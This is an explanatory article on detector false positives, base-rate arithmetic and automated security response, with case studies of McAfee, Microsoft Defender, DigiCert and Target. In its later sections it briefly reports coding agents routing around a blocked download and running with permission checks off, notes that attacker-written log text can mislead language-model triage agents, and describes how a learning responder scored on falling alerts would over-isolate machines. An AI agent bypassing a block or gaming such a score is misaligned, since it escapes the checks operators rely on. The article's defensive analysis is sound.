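# Detector errors and automated security response

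## Detectors, alerts and automated responses

Organisations that run computer networks keep records of activity on them and search those records for signs of attack. This is usually the job of a security operations centre, or SOC. Its basic tool is the detector, which is a rule, statistical model or sensor that raises an alert when it classifies activity as malicious. For decades a person read each alert and decided what to do. Software now makes a growing share of those decisions, and it can lock out a user or disconnect a server from the network within seconds.

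Detectors sometimes raise alerts on harmless activity (false positives) and sometimes miss real attacks (false negatives, or missed alerts). An analyst who doubts an alert can call someone to check. A program that relies on the detector without checking will isolate a healthy machine after a false positive and leave an intruder in place after a false negative. How often this happens depends on the detector's error rates and on how rare attacks are, and most people misjudge the effect of rarity.

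### One attack, from log record to response

A break-in at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research computing centre at the University of Illinois, shows the whole chain. Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed it from the centre's alerts and incident report in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*

At 03:42 on 10 November 2021 an attacker connected to a server through its database program, using an account with no password. Connections like this leave a log record, but no detector classified this one as suspicious, so no alert followed. Two minutes later the attacker downloaded three files, and the server began to probe machines elsewhere on the internet. It contacted 250 different machines within five seconds, which matched a rule and triggered the first alert at 03:44. By 07:11 there were 1,101 alerts, all but one about the same server.

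The next step is triage, which means deciding whether to close an alert, investigate it or act on it. An analyst recognised the attack at 07:11, almost three and a half hours after the first alert, and blocked all traffic to and from the server. The attacker had also scanned at least 35 machines inside the centre's network, but an automatic blocker, the Black Hole Router, had already cut off that scanning.

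Blocking an address is one of several standard responses. Software can also quarantine a file so that it no longer runs, or isolate a host, which disconnects a machine from the rest of the network. It can block a domain, so that no machine in the organisation reaches that internet address, or disable an account. Security teams call these responses containment when they cut off a suspected attacker. Closing the alert is also a response, but it changes nothing on the network. If a real attack caused the alert, closing it is a wrongful closure.

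Three kinds of agent choose among these responses. A playbook is a fixed set of instructions that specifies which action to take when a given rule fires at a given severity. The Black Hole Router, for example, blocks addresses whose traffic matches high-confidence patterns. A reinforcement-learning policy is trained on many simulated attacks, receives a score for each outcome and gradually learns to choose the actions that score well. A language-model agent reads the alert and the surrounding logs as text, may look up more information, and then writes a verdict or calls a tool that carries out the response. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tests one design in which the model receives an alert, up to 25 of the events behind it and background on the users and machines involved. If the model answers "benign" with a stated confidence of 0.7 or more, the alert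 closes and no analyst reads it.

None of these agents can observe the system's true state directly, so each works from an observation that may differ from it. Some agents turn their observations into a belief, which is a probability for each state the system might be in. A policy, written or learned, maps observations or beliefs to actions. A simple playbook maps alerts directly to actions without forming a belief.

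*SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), sponsored by the security company Rapid7, found that 76% of organisations used predefined playbooks to link detection to response, while 36% used machine learning. Two thirds had automated part of their response, but only 13% had automated it fully, down from 16% a year earlier. Lemon attributes the drop to caution about false positives and their effect on the business. SANS (2026) found AI or machine-learning tools in 79% of SOCs, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow.

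### How likely an alert is to be real

Each event a detector examines has one of four outcomes. A malicious event is a true positive if it raises an alert and a false negative if it doesn't. A harmless event is a false positive if it raises an alert and a true negative if it doesn't. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that raise an alert. The false-negative rate is the share of malicious events that raise no alert, and the detection rate is one minus the false-negative rate.

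An agent handling an alert needs to know the detector's precision, which is the share of alerts that are real attacks. Precision depends on the detector's two error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all events that are malicious.

The derivation is short. Suppose a network produces N events and a share b of them is malicious. If the detection rate is d, the malicious events produce N × b × d alerts. If the false-positive rate is f, the harmless events produce N × (1 − b) × f alerts. Precision is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels:

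precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Bayes' theorem converts the probability of an alert given an attack into the probability of an attack given an alert.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied the formula to a small hypothetical site with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and 1,000,000 audit records a day. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million were malicious, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

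| False-positive rate per record | False alerts a day | Precision if the detector catches every malicious record | Precision if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 66% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2% | 1% |

At this site, 98 of every 100 alerts would be false from a detector that correctly ignored 99.9% of harmless records and never missed an attack. Harmless records outnumber malicious ones by about 50,000 to one, so misclassifying even a small fraction of them can produce more alerts than all the attacks do. Raising the detection rate from 70% to 100% adds only eight points to precision in the top row, whereas a tenfold cut in the false-positive rate raises precision from 17% to 66%. Axelsson concluded that the limit on a detector's usefulness is its ability to suppress false alarms. Axelsson acknowledged that the inputs were assumptions,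 but the result holds wherever attacks are this rare.

### Why the unit matters

All of those figures count records. Axelsson also grouped the records into events of ten, which gives 100,000 events a day, two of them malicious. A false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 then means 100 false alerts a day instead of 1,000. Precision stays at 2% because the number of true alerts falls in the same proportion.

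Precision changes when alerts and incidents are counted together. The top row of the table has 20 true alerts and ten false ones, a precision of 66%. If software merges the true alerts into two incidents, one for each intrusion, but leaves the false ones separate because they are scattered over the day, an analyst opens twelve items and finds two real attacks. Precision is then 17%, although the detector has not changed.

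Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, described a harsher case. Some detectors judge each network packet, a small unit of data, and a large organisation may receive about 120 million packets an hour. If 0.37% of them produce a false positive, a figure typical of published research, analysts face roughly 442,700 false alerts an hour. At twelve alerts per analyst per hour, the organisation would need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. Erbacher also found that researchers use "false alarm rate" for several different formulas. Some mean the share of harmless events that raise alerts, others mean the share of alerts that are false, and a few mean the share of attacks that go undetected. The detector in the bottom row of Axelsson's example has a false alarm rate of 0.1% by the first formula and 98% by the second.

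The same arithmetic makes silence look safe. When no alert has sounded, the probability that a record is harmless is

(1 − b) × (1 − f) / ((1 − b) × (1 − f) + b × (1 − d))

With Axelsson's base rate, the probability that a record without an alert is harmless is close to 1 whatever the detector does. If the detector misses nine malicious records in ten, the probability is still about 99.998%. It would be practically the same with the detector switched off, because almost every record is harmless to begin with. An agent that is reassured by the lack of an alert has therefore learned very little from the detector. But at a site with two intrusions every day, a whole day without alerts means that the detector missed both.

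### What better detection buys

Security teams now rarely act on a single record. They first combine weak evidence from several sources. Canale measured how much this helps in a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. The company has 200 employees, 35 kinds of log and about 415,000 events a day. Canale injected 26 types of attack, along with innocent behaviour that resembles them.

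The simplest detectors were signatures, which are fixed patterns of known-bad behaviour matched against one event at a time. They found 73% of the attacks and raised 4,640 false positives a day, about one for every 90 events. Fusion methods treat each detector's output as a signal and combine the signals that concern the same person, device or service. In the version Canale recommends, each person, device or service has a risk score r between 0 and 1. A new signal of weight w changes the score to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w). The weight is the signal's score divided by 1 + n/10, where n is the number of times a day that its rule fires.

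Discounting signals from rules that fire often reduced false positives from 290 a day to 30 with no loss of detection. Suppose two signals arrive, each with a score of 0.6. If they come from rules that almost never fire, the first raises the risk to 0.6 and the second raises it to 0.84, which is above the alert threshold of 0.7. If the rules fire 90 times a day, each signal counts for only 0.06 and the risk ends near 0.12.

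Analysts can read only a limited number of alerts, so Canale also ranked each method's alerts by score and counted the attacks found before false positives exceeded ten a day.

| Method in Canale's simulation | False positives a day | Attacks found | Attacks found within ten false positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Baselines of normal behaviour | 317 | 56% | 7% |
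| Correlation rules with exceptions for known harmless cases | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Fusion that discounts common signals | 30 | 62% | 49% |
| The same fusion, fed by the rules with exceptions | 11 | 63% | 63% |
| Fusion across linked people and machines, fed by the same rules | 19 | 71% | 71% |

The gap between 0% and 71% overstates the benefit of fusion, since few competent teams run raw signatures. Rules that a team has already tuned are a fairer comparison, and fusion improves on them by 11 to 19 percentage points. Links between people and machines matter most when an attack crosses several systems. With the same limit of ten false positives, passing risk along those links raised the share of such attacks found from 62% to 81%.

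These results are best cases, because every system in the simulation keeps a log and every log identifies its users and machines correctly. When Canale ran the methods on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the methods found the staged attacks within the budget only once. The best method's detection rate also fell from 97% to 30% on ten new attack types, which Canale wrote after tuning the rules. Detection would also be harder at a company ten times the size, because there would be ten times as much background noise for each attack. One of the fusion pipelines found 62% of attacks within the budget at the original size, but only 32% at ten times that size.

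### False alarms in working security teams

Evidence from real SOCs is patchier, partly because few of them let researchers in. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's remark, not a measurement. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and two disagreed. On whether the tools frequently miss attacks, five agreed, six disagreed and nine took no side. That split may reflect the difficulty of noticing missed attacks more than the tools' performance, since missed attacks, unlike false positives, don't appear in a queue.

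In the interviews, analysts also made a distinction that the error rates don't show. They used "false alarm" only for an alert with no security event behind it. They said benign triggers were much more common. In a benign trigger, the rule matches exactly what its author intended, but the activity has a legitimate reason. For example, one customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off an alert for a database attack. A benign trigger still counts as a false positive because the activity is harmless, but repairing the detector will not remove it, since a person or program has to know about the furniture to recognize the sale as legitimate.

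Yang and colleagues later measured this at the supercomputing centre. Of 14.4 million network alerts between December 2020 and July 2022, at least 49% were benign triggers and 27% came from attacks that failed. The researchers could not explain another 24%. Successful attacks accounted for 1,114 alerts, or 0.01%, and one intruder probably caused nearly all of them, since the database break-in alone produced 1,101. The network alerts also missed four of the eleven successful attacks in the longer period from 2018 to 2022.

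The centre's automatic blocker handled 44.9% of the alerts, leaving about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. The researchers classified roughly four in ten of the alerts it acted on as benign triggers. Some of these came from outside security companies that scan the network, and blocking a scanner presumably does little damage. The same error rate would do more damage in a program that disables accounts. The most persistent address on the list of attackers, with attempts on 573 days, actually belonged to a test scanner that a member of the SOC had set up and never documented.

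Many teams have kept automatic responses switched off for this reason. Alahmadi and colleagues recall the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. Its new detection tool spotted the malware and could have deleted it automatically, but Target's security staff had disabled that function, and the human team that received the alert did nothing.

More recent surveys suggest that the load has not eased. Lemon reports that 73% of organisations named false positives as a main obstacle to detection in 2025, up from 64% the year before. According to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026), a Ponemon Institute survey found that the average organisation receives 4,330 alerts a day, has seven people to handle them and investigates 37%. Crogl, which sells AI software for investigating alerts, paid for the survey. If the figures are roughly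 right, about 2,700 alerts a day are not investigated, and an attack among them could succeed even though it was detected.

Measured data from one company support this. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, recorded 15,060 alerts in under six days from six detection rules on 44 production servers. An attack they staged caused 1,866 of the alerts, and the rest were false. The share of real alerts ranged from 1% to 98% across their eight datasets, so a team can learn almost nothing about precision on one dataset from precision on another. They left out a further dataset, the one most like Axelsson's imagined site, because only two of its roughly 130,000 alerts came from an attack, and so few real cases would make the statistics unstable.

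An alert's severity label is a weak guide to whether the alert is real. Uetz and colleagues scored how well different methods rank real alerts above false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Severity alone averaged 0.72, while a weighted combination that also used the number, variety, rarity and timing of nearby alerts averaged 0.92.

People also make errors when they triage alerts. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed twelve SOC employees real alerts from their own workplace. The employees correctly judged whether alerts were true or false 83% of the time, but they could seldom give a correct reason. Past analyst verdicts are an obvious source of training labels for automated triage. If this error rate is typical, about one in six of those labels would be wrong, though twelve people at one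 SOC is a small sample.

### When harmless software behaves like an intruder

A detector's false-positive rate also depends on what harmless users do, which has changed now that programmers work with AI coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. These agents write software and run commands on the programmer's machine. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* describes how they set off rules that the security company wrote to catch human attackers.

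A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *AI 編碼工具觸發端點資安規則 恐模糊正常與惡意行為界線*, covers seven days of Sophos data from Windows machines in June 2026. Access to stored credentials made up 56.2% of the activity that Sophos blocked. In one case, Codex tried to download the Python installer with a built-in Windows tool, was blocked, and immediately switched to another tool, as intruders typically do. Cursor wrote a file to the Windows startup folder, which attackers use to keep their code running after a restart.

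Intezer, a vendor that investigates alerts for its customers, has published figures on how common this is. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that about 73,000 of 16.9 million alerts (0.43%) involved AI tools, and that the volume of these alerts grew by 685% between February and June 2026. Intezer's *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) classes 94.1% of them as noise, meaning legitimate activity that triggered an older rule. Another 5.8% revealed a genuine exposure, such as a coding agent running with its permission checks turned off, and 0.02%, or around 15 alerts, were confirmed attacks. Intezer classified its own customers' alerts and has a product to sell, but the proportions are about what the base-rate arithmetic would predict.

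Silencing the rules that coding agents keep setting off can hide real attacks. Sophos advises teams to adjust some of these rules, for example by checking which program launched the activity, but to keep the rules on credentials strict, since a hijacked agent would read the same passwords as a legitimate one. Canale's simulation shows how discounting a noisy signal can reduce detection. A program that runs for the first time is a useful warning only while new programs are rare. When 300 harmless new programs arrived each day, fusion gave the warning so little weight that its detection rate for malicious new programs fell from 70% to 5%. A separate model that examined the program files themselves found 95% of those attacks with no more than about five false positives a day, but it raised between 57 and 539 when Canale gave it harmless software built with unfamiliar tools.

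## How false and missed alerts cause harm

Detector errors cause harm only through the response, when a program removes something the machine needs or nobody intervenes to stop an attacker. Two large antivirus vendors made nearly the same mistake sixteen years apart, with very different results. Only one of the automatic responses broke the connection needed for the repair.

### An antivirus update disables Windows

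On 21 April 2010 the security company McAfee released version 5958 of its virus definitions, the file of patterns that its scanner looks for on each computer. The new version included a pattern for the Windows virus W32/Wecorl.a, but on computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3 the pattern also matched svchost.exe, a part of Windows that runs many background services. eWeek's *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* quotes McAfee's statement that the detection had passed the company's quality testing. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* attributes the error to a change in McAfee's quality assurance environment.

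The scanner mistakenly tried to clean svchost.exe, then blocked access to the file or quarantined it. *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* (Bruneau, 2010) includes reports from that day by administrators whose machines restarted in an endless loop and lost all network access. If the scanner had only raised an alert, the mistake would have taken each administrator a few minutes to deal with.

The bad update led to days of manual work because the affected computers lost their network connection. Many companies used a McAfee tool called ePolicyOrchestrator to send new definitions to all their computers. The tool spread the faulty file quickly, as Bruneau noted, but it could not reverse the damage because the affected machines were offline. McAfee withdrew the update and released a corrected version, 5959, along with a small patch. A technician then had to start each computer in safe mode, a minimal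 form of Windows, copy the patch onto it, and restore svchost.exe if the scanner had removed it. One administrator expected to walk to 1,000 computers with a USB stick, although IEEE Spectrum lists the loss of USB among the symptoms. Another found a script that fetched the patch from a server as each machine started, but it worked only where svchost.exe was still in place.

The Register's *Rogue McAfee update strikes police, hospitals and Intel* lists police in Kansas City, about a third of Rhode Island's hospitals and the University of Kansas Hospital among the victims. Kentucky state police had to shut down the computers in their patrol cars, according to Deccan Herald's *McAfee antivirus program goes berserk*. So many people looked for instructions that McAfee's support forum went down for a time. Criminals also posted fake advice, and Prince (2010), in *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make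 Businesses Consider Controlled Approach*, reports that the antivirus company ESET found three malicious links among the top ten results of one Google search about the problem.

McAfee said that the update did not harm companies that had left the "Scan Processes on Enable" option off, which was the default. The faulty pattern was the same everywhere, so whether it caused an outage depended on how each organisation had configured the scanner.

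### A trojan warning about trusted certificates

The second case began with a real attack on DigiCert, a certificate authority, which is a company that vouches for the identity of websites and software publishers. In April 2026 an attacker broke into its support systems and obtained code-signing certificates, which make a program look as if it comes from a legitimate publisher. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026) reports that DigiCert revoked 60 certificates, 27 of which it tied to the attacker. Someone had used the stolen certificates to sign malware called Zhong Stealer.

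On 30 April, Microsoft released a new detection for malicious certificates in Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. The detection logic was too broad, according to Underhill (2026) in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*. It classified two of DigiCert's root certificates as a trojan, which is malware disguised as something harmless. Windows keeps a list of root certificates, called the trust store, and accepts a website or program if its certificate leads back to one on the list. According to Notebookcheck, the two DigiCert certificates are on virtually every Windows machine.

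On affected machines, Defender quarantined the two entries, as it does with any high-severity malware, and this removed them from the trust store. *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert Root Certificates as malware* (2026) lists browser warnings on legitimate sites, software that fails its signature check, and interrupted services as risks, rather than as counted outages. Underhill does report one concrete harm, which people caused when some organisations mistook the alerts for a real infection and rebuilt whole systems that had nothing wrong with them.

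A thread on Microsoft's support forum shows how hard it was to tell whether the warning was a false positive. Sandlund (2026) asked this on 3 May in *Trojan:Win32/Cerdigent.A!dha*. Ten seconds later, an AI system automatically replied that nothing in its context marked the detection as a known false positive, and advised treating any file that was not known and explicitly trusted as malicious. One user wrote that Microsoft was removing root certificates that criminals were exploiting, a mistaken explanation that the recent breach made believable. Another correctly suspected a false positive because two other security products, SentinelOne and Arctic Wolf, had not raised an alert, although all three products usually did in genuine cases.

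By that afternoon, a volunteer moderator could point to a corrected version of the definitions. In DigiCert's statement, *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*, Hanspal (2026) told customers that updating Defender should restore any missing certificates automatically. The affected computers were still running and online, so they could receive the repair through the same channel that had delivered the error. McAfee's customers had lost that channel. Whether computers can still receive a repair this way depends entirely on what the response removes, which the severity of an alert does not indicate.

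### Why an average error rate hides the danger

Both updates would look harmless in a table of average error rates. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 machines, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of a false positive that disables it. If the errors are independent, about ten machines fail each day. The average is also ten a day if all the machines use the same signature file and, on one day in 1,000, that file is faulty and disables every one of them.

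| 10,000 machines, average of ten failures a day | Independent errors | One shared faulty signature |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on a typical day | 4 to 16 | 0 |
| Failures on the worst day in 1,000 | about 21 | 10,000 |
| Chance that a 30-day trial shows no failure | practically zero | 97% |

Technicians who can repair 100 machines a day would deal with the independent failures each morning, but they would need 100 days to repair the machines hit by the shared failure. A month's trial of the shared system would almost always have shown no failures, so they would also have had no warning.

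Most real systems lie between these extremes. For N machines that each fail with probability p, the variance of the daily number of failures is

N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between failures on any two machines. With no correlation the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is about 3 machines. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to about 32, and full correlation raises it to 316. A weak link between machines is therefore enough to make bad days much worse, because the formula multiplies the correlation by the number of machines.

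McAfee told Prince that the update affected 0.5% of its corporate customers. If 0.5% of computers had failed independently, a hospital with 6,000 of them would have lost about 30. Upstate University Hospital in Syracuse, New York, lost 2,500 of its 6,000, according to local reports cited by The Independent, and the University of Michigan's health system and medical school lost 8,000 of 25,000. The failures were concentrated in organisations whose computers ran the same version of Windows with the same settings and took updates from the same central tool.

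Detection that runs as a cloud service can spread an error even more widely. On 2 September 2026, Microsoft's link-checking service classified Google Search links in emails and Teams messages as malicious and blocked them for about seven and a half hours, as TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware* reports. The error reached customers without their installing anything, and they had nothing to repair once Microsoft corrected it.

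Missed alerts can also be shared across machines. If a signature fails to match a new piece of malware on one machine, it will fail on every other machine that has the same signature, and an attacker who gets past it once can expect to do so again. A second detector built on different principles protects against this better than extra copies of the first, which add little. The forum user who compared Defender with two other products benefited from this kind of variety.

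### When a real attack meets no response

An attack can go unanswered because no detector raised an alert, because someone closed the alert as harmless, or because nobody dealt with the alert. DigiCert's breach is an example of the first. The attacker used the customer chat to send the support team a malicious file disguised as a screenshot. Security software blocked several attempts, but the attacker compromised two support computers. The company found and contained one within 24 hours, but the other stayed under the attacker's control for almost two weeks.

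Help Net Security quotes DigiCert as saying that the security sensor on the second computer was "absent, degraded, or non-reporting". DigiCert later corrected this to say that it had never installed or configured the software there. On a console that lists only alerts, such a computer looks the same as a healthy one. A lack of alerts is weak evidence that a machine is clean if its sensor is working, but if the sensor is missing, it is no evidence and should not change the agent's belief. To tell these cases apart, the agent needs a separate signal that each sensor is running.

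Once DigiCert knew that an attacker had sent malicious files to its support staff and that one of them had worked, it also had reason to suspect the other support computers, which were much more likely to be infected than an average machine in the company. DigiCert, which described itself as lucky, discovered the second infection only after an outside security researcher reported the misused certificates.

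In the 2013 theft from Target, by contrast, the retailer's detectors worked. *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff, reconstructs the sequence of events from press reports and expert analyses.

| Date in 2013 | Attackers | Detectors and defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Enter the network | No known alert |
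| 15–28 November | Put malware on a few tills | Symantec antivirus flags a server around 28 November |
| 30 November | Have infected most tills; install malware to move the data out | FireEye, a malware detection system, raises urgent alerts about the same server |
| 2–3 December | Update that malware twice and start sending data out | FireEye raises more alerts |
| 12 December | Still collecting card data | The Justice Department tells Target about suspicious card activity |
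| 15 December | Lose their access | Target confirms the theft and removes the malware from nearly all tills |

Target's FireEye detection tool raised its first alerts about two days before any data left the network. *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (Schneier, 2014) quotes Bloomberg Businessweek as saying that a prompt response would have prevented the theft. According to the magazine's account, summarised in MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014), Target had paid $1.6 million for the tool and had a monitoring team in India, but the security team in Minneapolis did not act when it heard about the alerts.

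Target gave a slightly different account. Its chief financial officer, John Mulligan, testified at the hearing published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2015) that Target's systems logged more than a billion activities a day. Software narrowed these to a few hundred events for the security staff, who opened dozens of cases. Some of the intruders' activity had reached the staff, and they had evaluated it. A company spokeswoman told reporters that the team had decided it "did not warrant immediate follow up", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act*.

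If that is right, the failure was closer to wrongly closing an alert than to neglecting one, and it needs a different remedy, because more staff can get through a backlog but may repeat a misjudgement. Target's account is plausible, partly because it reflects poorly on the company. The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the attackers had disguised the program as a legitimate product from the software company BMC. The Senate staff suggested that analysts might have taken the alert for a false positive if the system raised alarms often. However, two separate products had flagged the same server within about two days of each other, which should have counted for more than either warning alone.

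### What it cost to leave the decision to people

The evidence that Target had switched off FireEye's automatic deletion comes mainly from a Businessweek article, which cited two people who had audited FireEye's performance after the breach. MPR News, the Senate staff and Gadgets 360's *Target declined to act on early alerts of cyber breach* (2014) repeat the claim, but all rely on that article. Mulligan told the senators that their staff's report was "very well done", which lends the claim some support but does not confirm every detail in the report.

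Two security experts quoted by Gadgets 360 estimated that the vast majority of FireEye's customers switched the function off, because the product was known for flagging harmless data as malware and could halt a company's email and web traffic. Edward Kiledjian, head of information security at the aircraft maker Bombardier Aerospace, told Businessweek that security teams typically want to make the final decision themselves, but that they must then find and clean infected computers quickly. Target kept the decision for itself but did not find and clean its infected computers quickly.

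Automatic deletion would probably have delayed the thieves, though it might not have stopped them. The alerts concerned the malware that carried data out of the network. Deleting it would have left the card-reading malware on the tills and the thieves inside the network, and they had already shown they could install new versions within days. But each deletion would have slowed them down, and staff would have found it harder to dismiss a program that kept coming back.

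The thieves took about 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million people. At the hearing, Senator Claire McCaskill put the cost at $61 million for Target and about $200 million for banks and credit unions. Mulligan confirmed the $61 million figure for the final quarter of 2013. Most of the loss therefore fell on organisations that had no say in how Target configured its detector. A company that weighs the harm from a false deletion against only its own losses from a breach will choose less automation than one that counts everyone's losses.

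### How responses distort later evidence

An agent's action changes the system it then observes. When an agent isolates a machine, for example, detectors that watch network traffic have less to examine. Some security products keep a private channel open to collect the isolated machine's records, but cutting the machine off at a network switch closes that channel too. With either method, alerts about the machine fall sharply whether it was infected or healthy. An agent that treats this drop as proof of success will score every isolation as correct, and a learning system scored this way will isolate more and more machines.

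Reimaging a computer means erasing it and reinstalling its software. This removes most malware, but it also erases the contents of memory, the malicious files and any logs stored only on that machine. Investigators need these to work out how the attacker got in, which other machines to check, and whether the alert was a false positive. The organisations that rebuilt healthy systems because of the Defender alert destroyed the best evidence that the systems had been healthy. Copying the disk and memory first would preserve that evidence, but it delays the response.

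Closing an alert doesn't affect the machine, but it changes the records that teams use to decide which rules to relax and that developers use to train automated triage. Suppose 20 of 1,000 alerts are real attacks, and triage is right 83% of the time on both real attacks and harmless alerts, matching the overall accuracy that Moosmann and colleagues measured. Triage then passes on about 17 attacks and 167 harmless alerts, and wrongly closes about three attacks.

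Someone investigates the alerts that triage passes on, so most of the 167 eventually receive the right label. Nobody rechecks the alerts that triage closes, so nearly all the remaining errors are attacks recorded as harmless activity. A model trained on these records learns to close alerts about similar attacks, and each new closure adds another wrong example. Meanwhile, the number of reported false positives may fall, which would look like progress. Reopening a random sample of closed alerts is one way to check whether attacks are being missed.

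A written exception can do the same damage faster. During the McAfee outage, one of Bruneau's readers set the scanner to skip svchost.exe and asked whether that would prevent the problem. This was a reasonable emergency measure, but if left in place, it would also have made the scanner ignore any malware with the same file name, a common disguise because every Windows computer runs several copies of the real program. A harmless system can be wrongly listed as a threat for just as long, as the supercomputing centre's undocumented test scanner was on the centre's list of attackers.

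### False alarms that attackers provoke

The DigiCert thieves indirectly caused Defender's false positive, since Microsoft wrote the faulty detection in response to their attack. Nothing suggests that they planned it. But an attacker who knows how an automatic defence responds can deliberately trigger it to cause an outage. The attacker doesn't have to break into the system that fails, only to make a detector associate that system with an attack.

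Automatic blocking of network addresses is the oldest example. Some kinds of internet traffic carry a sender's address that the receiver cannot check. If an attacker sends hostile-looking traffic under someone else's address, a program that blocks the apparent sender will cut off an innocent party, such as a business partner or a service on which the whole network depends. Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham described this problem in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (1998), an early study of weaknesses in network intrusion detection. They warned that outsiders can use a detection system with automatic countermeasures as a means of attack if they can trigger its false positives.

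Account lockouts have a similar weakness. Many organisations lock an account after several wrong passwords to stop attackers from guessing. Anyone who can reach the login page and knows a person's username can therefore lock that person out. The Conficker worm, which spread through company networks from late 2008, guessed passwords in bulk and, as a side effect, locked staff out of their accounts wherever a lockout rule was in force.

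Attackers can also make a virus scanner remove a file by planting in it a pattern that the scanner looks for. In *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (2017), Christian Wressnegger and colleagues recovered such patterns from commercial scanners and showed how an attacker could use them to turn a scanner against its owner's data. A scanner that checks only for the pattern cannot distinguish a virus from an ordinary file into which someone has copied a fragment of one. Language-model agents can also be manipulated, because the logs they read may contain text that an attacker wrote to mislead them.

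An attacker can cause a detector that learns from traffic to keep producing false positives long after they have gone. In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (2006), Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok studied systems that write their own signatures from suspicious traffic. An attacker who mixes features of normal traffic into the suspicious samples can make such a system write a signature that blocks legitimate users.

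An attacker can also hide a real attack by provoking false alarms. Canale's fusion method discounts a rule that fires often, whatever the cause, so an attacker who repeatedly triggers a rule with harmless activity would make its alert on the real attack count for less. Staff may also weaken the defence. After a few false lockouts or blocked partners, they are likely to add exceptions or switch off the automatic response, as many of FireEye's customers did.

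For these reasons, an error rate measured without an adversary sets no limit on the error rate with one. A measured false-positive rate is an average over the harmless events that happened to occur during the test. If q(x) is the share of those events that are of type x, and a(x) is 1 when the detector raises an alert on that type and 0 when it doesn't, the rate is

f = sum over all x of q(x) × a(x)

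Suppose a detector raises false alerts on only one type of harmless event, which makes up one event in a million, and does so every time. Its measured false-positive rate is 1 in 1,000,000, far better than that of any detector in Axelsson's example. An attacker who discovers that type of event and can produce it can trigger thousands of false alerts, however rare it normally is. If the organisation's machines all have the same detector, the same attack works on each of them.

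The false-negative rate can also mislead, because attackers can try again. If attempts are independent, a filter that stops 90% of malicious files will let through at least one of ten about 65% of the time, even if the attacker learns nothing from the failures. DigiCert's defences blocked several files before the attacker succeeded.

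## How sure an agent should be before it acts

An agent that receives an alert can act on it or leave it alone, and either choice may be a mistake. The better choice depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm each mistake would do. In decision theory, the harms of the two mistakes determine a threshold, which is the probability of attack above which acting does less harm on average than leaving the alert alone. Each action has its own threshold, so the same alert can justify one response but not another.

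### The cost of acting and of not acting

Let p be the probability that an attack caused the alert, given everything the agent has observed. Let C_FP be the net cost of acting on a harmless case, meaning the cost of acting minus the cost of leaving the case alone. Let C_FN be the extra cost of not acting on an attack, meaning the cost of leaving the attack alone minus the cost of acting on it. Acting then adds an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not acting adds p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

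p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Both costs are differences between acting and not acting, because a cost the organisation bears either way doesn't affect the choice. Suppose an intruder left alone on a payment server would do 1,250 units of damage. Isolating the server stops payments, which costs 1,000 units whether or not there is an intruder. In a real attack, isolation therefore saves only 250 units, and the threshold is 1,000 / 1,250, or 0.80.

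The table compares this with two milder responses, again with invented costs. The precisions of 66% and 2% come from the best and worst detectors in Axelsson's example.

| Action | C_FP | C_FN | Threshold | If 66% of alerts are real | If 2% are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a machine's memory | 1 | 100 | 0.01 | Act | Act |
| Isolate a laptop | 10 | 100 | 0.09 | Act | Don't act |
| Isolate a payment server | 1,000 | 250 | 0.80 | Don't act | Don't act |

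At 66% precision, isolating the payment server after every alert would cause an average loss of 340 units per alert through needless outages and prevent a loss of 165. At 2% precision, isolating a laptop would cause a loss of 9.8 units and prevent a loss of 2. A single cut-off of 0.5 for all three actions would be far too high for copying memory and too low for isolating the server.

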